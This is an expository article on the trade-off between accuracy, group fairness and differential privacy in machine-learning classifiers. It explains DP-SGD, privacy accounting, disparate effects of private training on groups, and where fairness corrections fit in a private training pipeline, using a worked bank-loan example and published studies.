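# Accuracy, fairness and privacy in machine learning: measuring the three-way trade-off and choosing target levels

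## The three quantities and the frontier between them

The trade-off between accuracy, fairness and privacy in machine learning is the difficulty of building one model that predicts well, gives similar outcomes to different groups of people and protects the privacy of the people whose records it was trained on. It mainly concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use them to make or support decisions about people. Separate research fields study privacy and fairness, each with its own definitions and tools, so anyone who wants both in one model first has to express them as numbers that can be considered alongside accuracy.

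Suppose a bank uses a classifier trained on past customers' files to predict from an applicant's income, debts and payment history whether that person will repay a loan. The bank approves everyone who is predicted to repay. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It counts all mistakes equally, which does not suit every task. Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) note in *FAIRPLAI* that medical users often care more about recall, the share of true cases a model finds, because a missed diagnosis can do serious harm.

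### Disparity and the group fairness measures

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 800 from one group and 200 from another. The characteristic that separates the groups, such as sex or race, is the sensitive attribute. Suppose also that the bank knows whether every applicant would have repaid, although in real life it never learns this about the people it refuses.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
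| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants who would repay | 480 | 80 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 432 | 60 |
| Approvals among those who would default | 48 | 12 |
| All approvals | 480 | 72 |

The classifier is right about 492 people who would repay and 380 who would default, so its accuracy is 87.2%. Disparity is the gap between the groups' approval rates. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, writes it as

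$$\text{disparity} = \left|\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0] - \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1]\right|$$

where Ŷ = 1 means approval and A marks the group. The first group's rate is 480/800, or 60%, and the second's is 72/200, or 36%. The disparity is 0.24. With more than two groups, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier of Fairness, Privacy*, compare each group with everyone outside it, for every possible prediction, and take the worst gap.

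Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group, which means a disparity of zero. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among the people who would repay. Equalized odds extends this requirement to the people who would default. The bank's classifier fails all three. It approves 90% of the people who would repay in the first group and 75% in the second. Among the people who would default, it approves 15% in the first group and 10% in the second.

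These measures can conflict. A perfect classifier would approve exactly the people who repay, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. It satisfies equalized odds, but its disparity is 0.20. The way to bring the disparity to zero with the fewest errors is to approve 40 people in the second group who will default. Accuracy drops from 100% to 96%, and equalized odds now fails, because a third of the second group's defaulters get loans and none of the first group's do.

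Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity partly because demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier. They also objected that a lender can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few people from one group.

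Their case assumes that the recorded outcome is a fair measure, though. If past discrimination helped decide who could repay, a classifier that matches the record perfectly carries that discrimination forward and still satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group (for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 repay) does not in general satisfy equalized odds.

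### Differential privacy

Anyone with suitable test data can estimate a finished model's accuracy and disparity, but differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can determine it by examining the model.

The idea is to compare two training runs, one with a particular customer's file in the data and one without it. A private procedure uses randomness, so each run could end in many different models, some likelier than others. Differential privacy requires the two sets of likelihoods to be close. Formally, a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

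$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number ε is the privacy budget. When δ = 0, ε = 0.1 means that one record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, and ε = 1 allows a factor of 2.72. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on the data, so the model would be useless. The choice of budget depends on how much protection a given ε provides to an actual person, which is a separate question.

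The second number, δ, is a small allowance for the ε limit to fail. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes graceful failure, where a somewhat looser limit still holds, from catastrophic failure, where the procedure reveals part of the data. The definition permits both. A procedure that picks one of n customers at random and publishes that customer's whole file satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so practitioners set δ below one over the number of records. With the noise normally used in private training, the limit fails gracefully.

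The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as a record. If each loan file is one record, a customer with three past loans has three records, and the stated ε applies to each file rather than to the customer. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore suggest treating all of one user's data as a single record when people contribute many examples.

### How DP-SGD works

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on those records, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. DP-SGD is the differentially private version. Song and colleagues introduced it for linear models in 2013, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to deep networks. Each round of DP-SGD has five steps.

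1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters with the same small probability L/N, independently of the others, so that L is the expected batch size.
2. Clip. Compute the gradient g for each record separately and shrink it if it is longer than a fixed bound C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
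4. Update. Move the parameters a small step against the noisy average gradient.
5. Count. Add the privacy cost of the round to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Without clipping, one unusual record could shift the model by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect. The clipping bound, C, is hard to choose because a small C distorts the direction of learning and a large C requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Clipping shrinks large gradients the most, so private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

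The counting step has improved a great deal. Abadi and colleagues showed that, up to a constant and within a certain range of ε, the noise has to satisfy

$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where q = L/N and T is the number of rounds. Halving ε takes twice the noise, and so does quadrupling the rounds. In their example, with 1% of the records in each batch, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 rounds, their method gave ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier method gave 9.34 for the very same training.

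Researchers are still improving the accounting methods used to compute ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that two newer numerical methods, PRV and Connect-the-Dots, give tighter bounds than the standard Rényi accountant, which descends from Abadi's method. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) then presented a new Rényi accountant that gives a smaller ε than so-called lossless accountants in most of its comparisons, with the biggest gains in long training runs. The lossless accountants still gave a smaller ε in some cases, with σ = 1 or few rounds. A tighter accounting method lowers the ε reported for a training run without changing the model, so two published values are comparable only if they were computed with the same method.

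The sampling step is a more serious source of error. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) point out that common software shuffles the records and splits them into batches, because independent sampling is hard to do at scale, but still reports the ε for independent sampling. They found that the privacy guarantees of the two methods can differ substantially. According to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), shuffling can lose significantly more privacy when σ is small. If a builder shuffles, the true ε may therefore be higher than the reported one.

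### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model is better than another overall, or Pareto-dominates it, if it is at least as good on all three quantities and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates. Here are five invented classifiers for the bank, the first of which is from the loan example.

| Model | Accuracy | Disparity | ε | Position |
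|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.24 | no limit | on the frontier |
| 2 | 84% | 0.06 | 8 | on the frontier |
| 3 | 82% | 0.10 | 8 | model 2 dominates it |
| 4 | 80% | 0.06 | 1 | on the frontier |
| 5 | 79% | 0.09 | 2 | model 4 dominates it |

The bank can discard models 3 and 5 without any debate about values, but not model 4. Model 4 is four points less accurate than model 2 but has a much smaller privacy budget, so it looks worse only if the comparison leaves out privacy. To choose one of the three remaining models as its operating point, the combination it will use, the bank must judge how much each quantity is worth.

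Papers differ on what counts as "achievable". *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines its frontier for accuracy and disparity over every possible decision rule, while Yaghini and colleagues define theirs over the models that training on a given dataset can produce. In practice, people can plot a frontier from only the models they have trained, so a better-tuned model may lie beyond the curve.

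Watson reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler in which this clearly happened. They trained four neural networks on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

| Network | Accuracy | Disparity | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.14% | 0.131 | no limit |
| Fair only | 79.25% | 0.057 | no limit |
| Private only | 84.03% | 0.136 | 0.1 |
| Private and fair | 82.98% | 0.048 | 0.1 |

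The private and fair network dominates the one that is only fair. Privacy cannot have improved the best achievable result, because a builder with no privacy requirement could train the same private network and ignore its guarantee. The fair-only network must therefore have fallen short of what was possible. Its accuracy was also unstable, with a spread of 3.5 points either way. The table does not support the claim in Watson's commentary that the private and fair network loses the most utility.

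### Why the goals conflict, and when they do not

Each pair of goals can conflict for a different reason. The noise added for privacy lowers accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy without privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Equalising outcomes also lowers accuracy, as it did for the perfect loan classifier. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) reports a result of Menon and Williamson that this loss of accuracy grows with the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. Fairness and privacy conflict because the bank has to know each applicant's group to equalise approval rates, and Sanchez and colleagues observe that privacy rules restrict this kind of information. The conflict is worse for small groups because the noise that hides one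 person in a count does not shrink with the group, so it distorts the approval rate of 100 people a hundred times as much as that of 10,000.

Any of these conflicts may not appear in a given dataset. Ponomareva and colleagues say that with enough data and computation, a private model can come close to the accuracy of a non-private one. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained networks on six datasets with DP-SGD at ε = 5, reusing the settings that had worked best without privacy. Overall accuracy fell on all six. The gap in approval rates widened significantly on only two of the five datasets where they could measure it, Adult and a census employment dataset. When they chose the clipping bound using a different performance measure, the gap again widened significantly on two of the five, this time the employment dataset and Compas, a dataset on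 re-arrest.

Accuracy and fairness can rise together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property tax assessment in the United States using 26 million sales. They defined fairness as owners of cheap homes not paying a larger share of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive ones, which is a different measure from a gap between groups. Most assessors work from sparse data, so their estimates drift towards the local average and overvalue cheap homes. Better data makes valuations both more accurate and fairer. In simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

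If there were no trade-off, the frontier would shrink to a single best model. The tax results do not show this, because current assessments are poor enough that a better model can improve both accuracy and fairness whatever shape the frontier has. Smith and colleagues leave open whether assessment models would eventually reach a point where more accuracy reduces fairness.

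## Measuring what private training does to each group

A bank that trains its loan classifier with DP-SGD should expect to lose some accuracy, and the loss may be larger for some groups of customers than for others. Before choosing a privacy budget or a disparity target, the bank needs to know how much of any gap between groups comes from private training. Measuring this requires comparing models trained on the same data with and without DP-SGD.

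1. Set aside test data with enough people from every group.
2. Tune a model without privacy. Try different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and keep the most accurate combination.
3. Tune another model with DP-SGD at a provisional privacy budget. Search again from scratch and include the clipping bound, because settings that suit ordinary training often suit private training badly.
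4. Train both models several times with different random seeds, since results vary between runs.
5. For each group, compute accuracy, the approval rate, the approval rates among people who would repay and people who would default, precision and AUC. Then compare the gaps in the two models.

Precision is the share of approved people who repay. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person who would repay higher than a random person who would default. It measures how well the model ranks people, so it does not depend on the cut-off score for approval.

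Training a third model, using DP-SGD with the settings from step 2, also helps. If the gap is wide in that model and narrow in the tuned private one, poor settings caused the wide gap. Papernot and Steinke showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) that tuning itself leaks a little private information, so it has to count towards the privacy budget.

### The original finding

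Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. In their clearest experiment, they cut the MNIST training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Compared with non-private training, DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy from 99% to 98% on the 2s and from 97% to 77% on the 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them.

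The same pattern appeared in data about people. One network learned to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Another learned to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and it lost far more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. In a test on age, the groups on which the ordinary model was already least accurate tended to lose the most accuracy.

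In most of these tests, the researchers made the small group scarce on purpose and compared only accuracy. Reptiles were an exception in a set of wildlife photographs, where the private model classified them well even though they were fairly rare.

### Why clipping and noise affect groups differently

A random batch of 256 MNIST images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended heavily on each of them. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s was also larger, with a length of 12 compared with less than 3 for the other digits. A network makes bigger errors on examples it has not yet learned, and these errors produce larger gradients, which clipping shrinks the most.

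Clipping each record's gradient changes the direction of learning as well as its speed. Suppose a batch holds three records from a large group, each with the gradient (1, 0), and one record from a small group with the gradient (0, 6). The sum is (3, 6), which points mostly in the small group's direction. A clipping bound of 1 shrinks the small group's gradient to (0, 1) and leaves the others unchanged, so the sum becomes (3, 1) and now mostly follows the large group.

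Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested whether clipping does more harm by changing the gradient's direction than by changing its length. They trained two MNIST networks without noise, one with only the length error and one with only the direction error. Accuracy was 99.0% on the 2s and 93.5% on the scarce 8s with the length error, and 96.8% and 84.1% with the direction error. This makes sense, because a higher learning rate can make up for steps that are too short but not for steps that go the wrong way.

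Noise has its own unequal effect. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, split the extra loss that each group suffers in a round of DP-SGD into a clipping part and a noise part. For group a, the noise part is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,C^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$$

where η is the learning rate, C the clipping bound and σ the noise level. These are the same for everyone. The last factor, Tr(H_a), is the curvature of the group's loss, which describes how sharply the group's errors grow when the parameters move away from a good setting. Groups with high curvature lose more from the same noise.

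Private training can affect groups differently partly because some groups have more people close to the decision boundary. If a bank approves everyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 50%, a small random change in the model can reverse the decision for an applicant at 51% but not for one at 95%. A group with many applicants near the cut-off will therefore have more of its decisions change.

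A builder cannot tell which group will lose more accuracy under private training just by counting records. Demelius and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others in which even an overrepresented group lost more accuracy because its gradients were larger. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result for small networks, tracing the unequal effect to clipping, imbalance in the data, and differences in the groups' features.

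### Rare groups and the long-tail argument

These explanations are about DP-SGD, but *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) shows that under certain conditions no private method can avoid the problem. The argument applies to long-tailed data, in which a few types of people are common and many others are rare, with only a few records each. Since no single record can change a private model much, the model can learn little about the rare types.

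There is a proof that, when δ is small enough, any private method will often misclassify a type that appears fewer than about (log 2)/ε times in the data, which is about seven times at ε = 0.1. With two equally likely labels, the chance of an error is more than one in six.

They illustrate the idea with a simple private procedure that flips each record's label with a fixed probability, then gives each type the label that most of its records now have. For ε = 0.1, that probability must be 47.5%. A type with three records then gets the wrong label 46% of the time, while a type with 10,000 records almost never does. If the common types make up most of the population, overall accuracy can be high even though the answers for rare types are little better than chance.

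In the most extreme case described, ε is below 1.11 and the method makes no mistakes on types that appear more than once. On some datasets, the overall error is then below 2.5%, but the error on rare types is at least 50 percentage points higher.

The argument assumes that the right label for one type gives no information about any other, but real classifiers generalize from similar people. It also needs a small ε. At ε = 5, (log 2)/ε is 0.14, less than one record, so the result no longer rules anything out. The label-flipping procedure would flip only 0.7% of labels at that ε and would rarely make a mistake on a type with three records. The loss on the 8s at ε = 6.23 is therefore probably due more to DP-SGD than to differential privacy itself, so better training methods could reduce it.

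Their experiments also support the point that group size alone does not explain the accuracy gap. They divided CelebA, a large set of photographs of faces, into small groups twice, using different attributes each time. The groups were similar in size both times, but private training caused a large accuracy gap in only one of the divisions.

### Whether tuning removes the harm

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues argued in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023) that earlier studies had blamed privacy for the effects of poorly chosen settings. Those studies had usually taken the best non-private model and added DP-SGD with little adjustment. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues searched separately for the best settings for private training, using five datasets of personal records, and compared groups defined by both sex and race.

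On Adult, the income dataset, the largest gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions was 0.28 without privacy. Training with DP-SGD at the non-private model's settings raised it to 0.47, and tuning the private model lowered it to 0.24. Compared with the non-private model, the tuned private model had a smaller gap in positive predictions on all five datasets and a smaller equalized odds gap on four. It did so even though its final training run used ε = 5, compared with ε = 27 for the untuned private model, to allow for the privacy budget that the search had used.

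The result was weaker for other measures. The AUC gap shrank on three datasets but grew on Adult, from 0.13 to 0.18.

Demelius and colleagues then tested the claim by adding tuned private models to their comparison of six datasets, again at ε = 5. Besides Adult, Compas and the census employment data (ACSEmployment), they used LSAC, which records bar exam results, CelebA, and a version of MNIST with few 8s. They compared two groups in each dataset, such as men and women, or digits 2 and 8. They tried all 384 combinations of settings for private training on the smaller datasets and a random sample of 150 on the larger ones. They trained each chosen model five times and checked whether differences were significant using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variance.

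| Gap between groups | Significantly wider with untuned private training | Tuning narrowed it | Tuning removed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Adult, Compas, CelebA, MNIST | Adult, LSAC, Compas | Compas |
| AUC | Compas, ACSEmployment, CelebA, MNIST | Compas, CelebA | Compas |
| Positive predictions | Adult, ACSEmployment | Adult | Adult |
| Equalized odds | Adult, ACSEmployment, CelebA | Adult | Adult |
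| Precision | MNIST | LSAC | none |

Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets, but it did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. On ACSEmployment it improved none of the fairness measures. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so a few of these entries could be due to chance. The sizes of the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, better show how much the groups differed.

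| Dataset | No privacy | Private, untuned | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Compas | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

LSAC is missing because its published figure for the tuned model, 9.2 points, contradicts the paper's significance test and looks like a misprint. Private training did serious harm on MNIST, and tuning did not help. On Adult, the harm was statistically significant but less than one percentage point.

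The Adult results also show that the conclusion can depend on the measure. Untuned private training widened the accuracy gap, but the AUC gap barely changed, going from 4.8 to 4.7 points. The two measures can give different results because only accuracy depends on the cut-off. If private training lowered the score of every applicant in one group by the same amount, their order would stay the same, and so would the group's AUC. But some of them would fall below the cut-off, which would change the group's accuracy.

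The opposite happened on ACSEmployment, where the task was to predict who has a job and the groups were people with and without difficulty seeing. People with difficulty seeing made up only 2% of the data. The tuned private model was almost as accurate overall as the non-private one, at 83.3%, and the accuracy gap between the groups stayed below one point. But two other gaps grew, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed. The gap in how often the model predicted that someone had a job grew from 38.5 to 41.0 points, and the equalized odds gap grew from 41.8 to 47.6.

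So Santana de Oliveira and colleagues were right that poor settings exaggerate the problem, but wrong to suggest that tuning generally removes it. Tuning is still worthwhile. Demelius and colleagues found that, across the full range of settings, tuning the private model directly gave higher accuracy and more predictable gaps than reusing the non-private settings.

### When a gap shrinks because the model has failed

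A private model with too much noise can give almost everyone the same answer. If the bank refuses every applicant, the approval rate is zero in both groups and so is the disparity. Sanyal and colleagues saw a similar effect in several experiments. At very small values of ε, the model was poor for everyone, so the accuracy gap was small. As they relaxed privacy, the model first became more accurate and less fair. Further relaxation narrowed the gap only after the model had reached reasonable accuracy.

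Bad settings can also shrink the gaps between groups by making the model less useful, even at a moderate ε. On Compas, the untuned private model of Demelius and colleagues was 54.6% accurate, compared with about 52% for predicting "no re-arrest" for everyone. The gap in its positive predictions fell from 26.4 points to 5.0. With the worst clipping bound, one private model on Adult never predicted a high income, so both the disparity and the equalized odds gap were zero.

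That model has a disparity of zero but an accuracy gap of 19 points. About 12% of the women and 31% of the men in the Adult data have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone is correct for about 88% of the women and 69% of the men. This may explain part of the small increase in the accuracy gap on Adult, since the gap will move from the original 11 points towards 19 as a model's predictions shift towards "low income" for everyone.

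A builder can catch this problem by comparing the private model with one that always gives the most common answer. If the two have similar accuracy, a small gap between groups is no evidence of fairness.

### Large pretrained models

The most encouraging results come from models trained on public data before any private training. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) used DP-SGD to adapt a network trained on 14 million ordinary images to chest X-rays. On CheXpert, a set of 224,000 X-rays, AUC was 90.0% without privacy and 89.2% at ε = 8. On the larger MIMIC-CXR dataset, it was 81.1% without privacy and 79.5% with it.

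They then compared patients by combinations of age, sex and race, averaging over 20 training runs. Each group's AUC differed from the overall AUC by about the same amount with and without privacy. The results varied more for small groups, but not consistently in either direction. They concluded that the wide gaps in earlier work came from inaccurate private models and are not inherent to private training.

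This is good evidence for medical imaging, although it rests on AUC, which can stay level while the rates of missed diagnoses change. The ACSEmployment result is another reason for caution, because a private model matched the ordinary model's overall accuracy there but still widened other gaps. Berrada and colleagues warn that the result may hold only for groups above a minimum size, and that the privacy guarantee does not cover the images used in pretraining.

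Private training can also make language models less factually accurate, even when they have been pretrained. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, adapted the language model GPT-J to about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI topics newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked the claims. Without privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 (not a statistically significant difference) and 31.6% at ε = 8. The privately trained models learned only facts that appeared several times in the data.

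Ramesh and colleagues studied rare facts and did not compare groups of people. But if private training loses information that appears in only a few records, facts about small groups are especially at risk. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had found something closer to a difference between groups in a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The private version was about as accurate overall as the ordinary one, but it favoured very common words. It did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and better for those with the smallest vocabularies.

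### Attempted remedies

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes an early method that gives each group its own clipping bound, so that clipping removes less from groups with large gradients. This is meant to make the loss of accuracy equal across groups. The method needs everyone's sensitive attribute during training, and Tran and colleagues note that setting the separate bounds uses extra privacy budget.

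DPSGD-Global-Adapt, from Esipova and colleagues, does not need the sensitive attribute. It multiplies every gradient in a batch by the same factor. In the example with four records, dividing all the gradients by 6 reduces the longest to a length of 1 and changes the sum from (3, 6) to (0.5, 1), which points in the same direction. Looking up the longest gradient would reveal something about the data, so the method estimates its length instead. It adjusts the estimate each round using a noisy count of the gradients that exceed it, and clips the few that are still too long after scaling. If the estimate is too high, the gradients become very small and training slows down.

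This worked well in the original tests, which used fixed settings. On a version of MNIST with few 8s, accuracy on the 8s was 84.3% without privacy and 26.3% with DP-SGD. Separate clipping bounds raised the DP-SGD figure to 59.3%, and DPSGD-Global-Adapt raised it to 65.5%. Accuracy on the 2s also rose slightly.

The advantage was less dependable when Demelius and colleagues tuned both methods, with DPSGD-Global-Adapt significantly narrowing the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets. The gap fell from 36.3 to 25.6 points on MNIST and from 9.3 to 8.0 on CelebA, but both gaps were still wider than without privacy. DPSGD-Global-Adapt seldom made anything worse, so it is reasonable to include in the search, but it does not reliably fix the problem.

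A model may also leak more about the members of one group than another. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) presents DP-SGD-S, a method that evens out this risk across groups but slightly reduces accuracy. The method left in place any gaps in outcomes that DP-SGD had produced.

### Choosing the measures to carry forward

Builders can use published results to decide what to check, but not to predict what will happen on a new task. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) observes that many evaluations cover only one family of models or a few fairness methods. With many measures to compare, a builder can also easily find one that makes a model look fair. The builder should therefore choose the main measures before seeing the results, based on how people will use the model.

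If the model makes yes-or-no decisions, the main measures should come from those decisions at the actual cut-off. The bank would use disparity. If it also cares about creditworthy applicants being refused, it would add the gap in approval rates among people who would repay. If a hospital uses the scores only to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first, AUC is more relevant.

AUC also helps the bank find the cause of a problem. If private training widens the approval gap but leaves each group's AUC unchanged, the scores have probably shifted, and adjusting the cut-offs may be enough. If one group's AUC has dropped, the model has become worse at telling that group's good and bad risks apart. Adjusting the cut-offs cannot correct this, so the builder needs better training, more data on that group or a larger privacy budget.

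The bank should also keep each group's figures, since a gap can close when the better-off group loses accuracy and the other gains none. For the next stages, it would keep overall accuracy, disparity and each group's approval rate among people who would repay.

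## Where to put the fairness step in a private training pipeline

A bank that has chosen its fairness measures can reduce disparity by balancing the training data, adding a penalty for disparity during training, or changing the finished model's decisions. The choice affects privacy as well as accuracy, because information about the groups usually comes from customers' records.

### Balancing the data before training

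The bank could drop records until both groups are about equally represented among the customers who repaid and among those who defaulted. But one customer's record then affects which other records the bank keeps.

Suppose the data contain 94 repaid loans from the second group and several hundred from the first, and the bank lets the groups' shares of the repaid loans differ by at most 0.05. It can then keep 103 of the first group's loans. If one more customer from the second group had repaid, it could keep 105. That customer would add three records to the training data, their own and two from the first group, but the ε of private training covers a change of only one record.

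Yaghini and colleagues turned this into a general result, Theorem 3.1 of their paper, in which γ is the disparity target. If the training procedure alone satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then balancing the data first and training afterwards satisfies only (Kε, Ke^{Kε}δ)-differential privacy, where

$$K = 2 + \left\lceil \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With γ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.105, which rounds up to 1, so K = 3. Training at ε = 1 then gives a guarantee of only ε = 3. Ignoring δ, one record can raise the probability of a result by a factor of 20 instead of 2.7.

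The other privacy parameter, δ, grows by a factor of about 60. A bank with 50,000 records that trained with δ = 0.00001 would end up with δ = 0.0006, which is 30 times 1/50,000. To get back to ε = 1 overall, the bank would have to train at ε = 1/3, with about three times as much noise.

A looser disparity target never lowers K and can raise it. K is 2 when γ is zero, 3 for any positive γ up to one third, and higher after that. With a looser target, more records from the larger group can be kept for each record in the smaller group, so adding one record can cause more of the others to be included.

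The theorem assumes that there are two groups and that the bank drops records according to a fixed ordering of all possible records, for example by income and then by debt. This ordering ensures that two datasets differing in one record still produce nearly the same balanced data. The result is a worst-case bound for this way of balancing, so a given dataset may leak less than three times as much. K = 3 does not apply to methods that reweight records instead of dropping them.

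Another weakness of balancing first is that the noise in private training can change predictions and reopen the gap. Yaghini and colleagues suggest using public data to decide how to balance, which avoids the extra privacy loss but doesn't stop the noise from reopening the gap.

### Correcting decisions after training

Correcting the finished model for fairness does not weaken the privacy guarantee if the correction uses only what the private procedure has already produced. The correction turns each possible model into a corrected one, so the probability of a given corrected model is the total probability of the models that lead to it. Differential privacy already limits how much one record can change that total.

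The same reasoning covers anything else the bank computes from a private output. For example, it could use a differentially private procedure to generate synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble the real ones, and then balance those as much as it likes. The balancing causes no further privacy loss unless the bank uses the real records again.

Most corrections use real records again. To move two approval rates closer together, the bank first has to measure them. Measuring them on the training records uses more of the privacy budget, but if the bank uses other customers' records instead, the model's privacy guarantee does not cover those customers.

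The usual solution is to add noise to the group statistics too. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) does this for a correction that equalizes error rates across groups. The original model never uses the sensitive attribute, so only the correction could reveal it. In *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate the share of records in each combination of group and prediction range, then add noise with a scale of 2/(nε) to each share, where n is the number of records.

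For the bank's 1,000 applicants at ε = 1, that noise would typically move the first group's approval rate by about a quarter of a percentage point and the second group's by about one point. Those shifts are small enough for a disparity target of 0.05, but the rate for a group of 20 people would move by about ten points.

A private procedure also cannot guarantee exact equality. Xian and colleagues summarize the argument for the case δ = 0. A model that is perfectly fair on one dataset may be unfair on another that differs by one record. If the procedure can produce that model from the first dataset, differential privacy requires that it can also produce the model from the second. The only exception is a model that gives everyone the same answer. A builder therefore has to accept a small disparity or a small chance of missing the target.

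Correcting for unfairness after training works well in practice. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared eight fairness methods on classifiers trained on private synthetic data, with three methods applied before training, two during and three after. The tests covered four datasets, three types of classifier and twelve privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, all run with 20 random seeds. Each model's score gave equal weight to how close it came to perfect predictions and how close it came to no gap between groups. The best method applied after training beat the best one applied before training in 72.8% of comparisons, and beat the best one applied during training in 79.2%.

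The margins were small, though, averaging 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale where zero is perfect. Methods applied during training kept accuracy close to the uncorrected private model's but reduced disparity less. One method applied before training brought disparity close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy.

Reducing one gap could also widen another. Across all the methods, disparity fell by 0.088 on average and the equal opportunity gap by 0.119, but the accuracy gap grew by 0.020. In their main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi fitted the post-training corrections to real records without privacy protection. When they repeated the experiments with private calibration data, post-training corrections still performed best.

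### Adding a penalty during training

The small random batches in DP-SGD make it hard to measure disparity during training. In a batch of 256, a group that makes up 2% of the data has about five members, too few to estimate its approval rate usefully. The bank could choose batches with a fixed number of people from each group, but it would lose much of the privacy benefit of random sampling. Measuring disparity on the training records would also use some of the privacy budget, which could otherwise go to more rounds of training.

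FairDP-SGD, one of two methods from Yaghini and colleagues, avoids both problems by measuring disparity on public data. In each round, the model makes predictions for a public dataset, and the penalty is the disparity of those predictions, again taken as the worst gap between any group and everyone else. The method multiplies this penalty by its weight, λ, and adds the result to the prediction error of each private record. It then clips the gradients and adds noise as usual, so the privacy accounting is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD.

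The public data need to include the sensitive attribute, but not whether anyone repaid. They also need to resemble the bank's own applicants, or the model will learn to close a gap in the wrong population. A large λ reduces how much the model learns about repayment from each record, because clipping applies to the penalty and the prediction error together, and the penalty takes up more of the clipped gradient.

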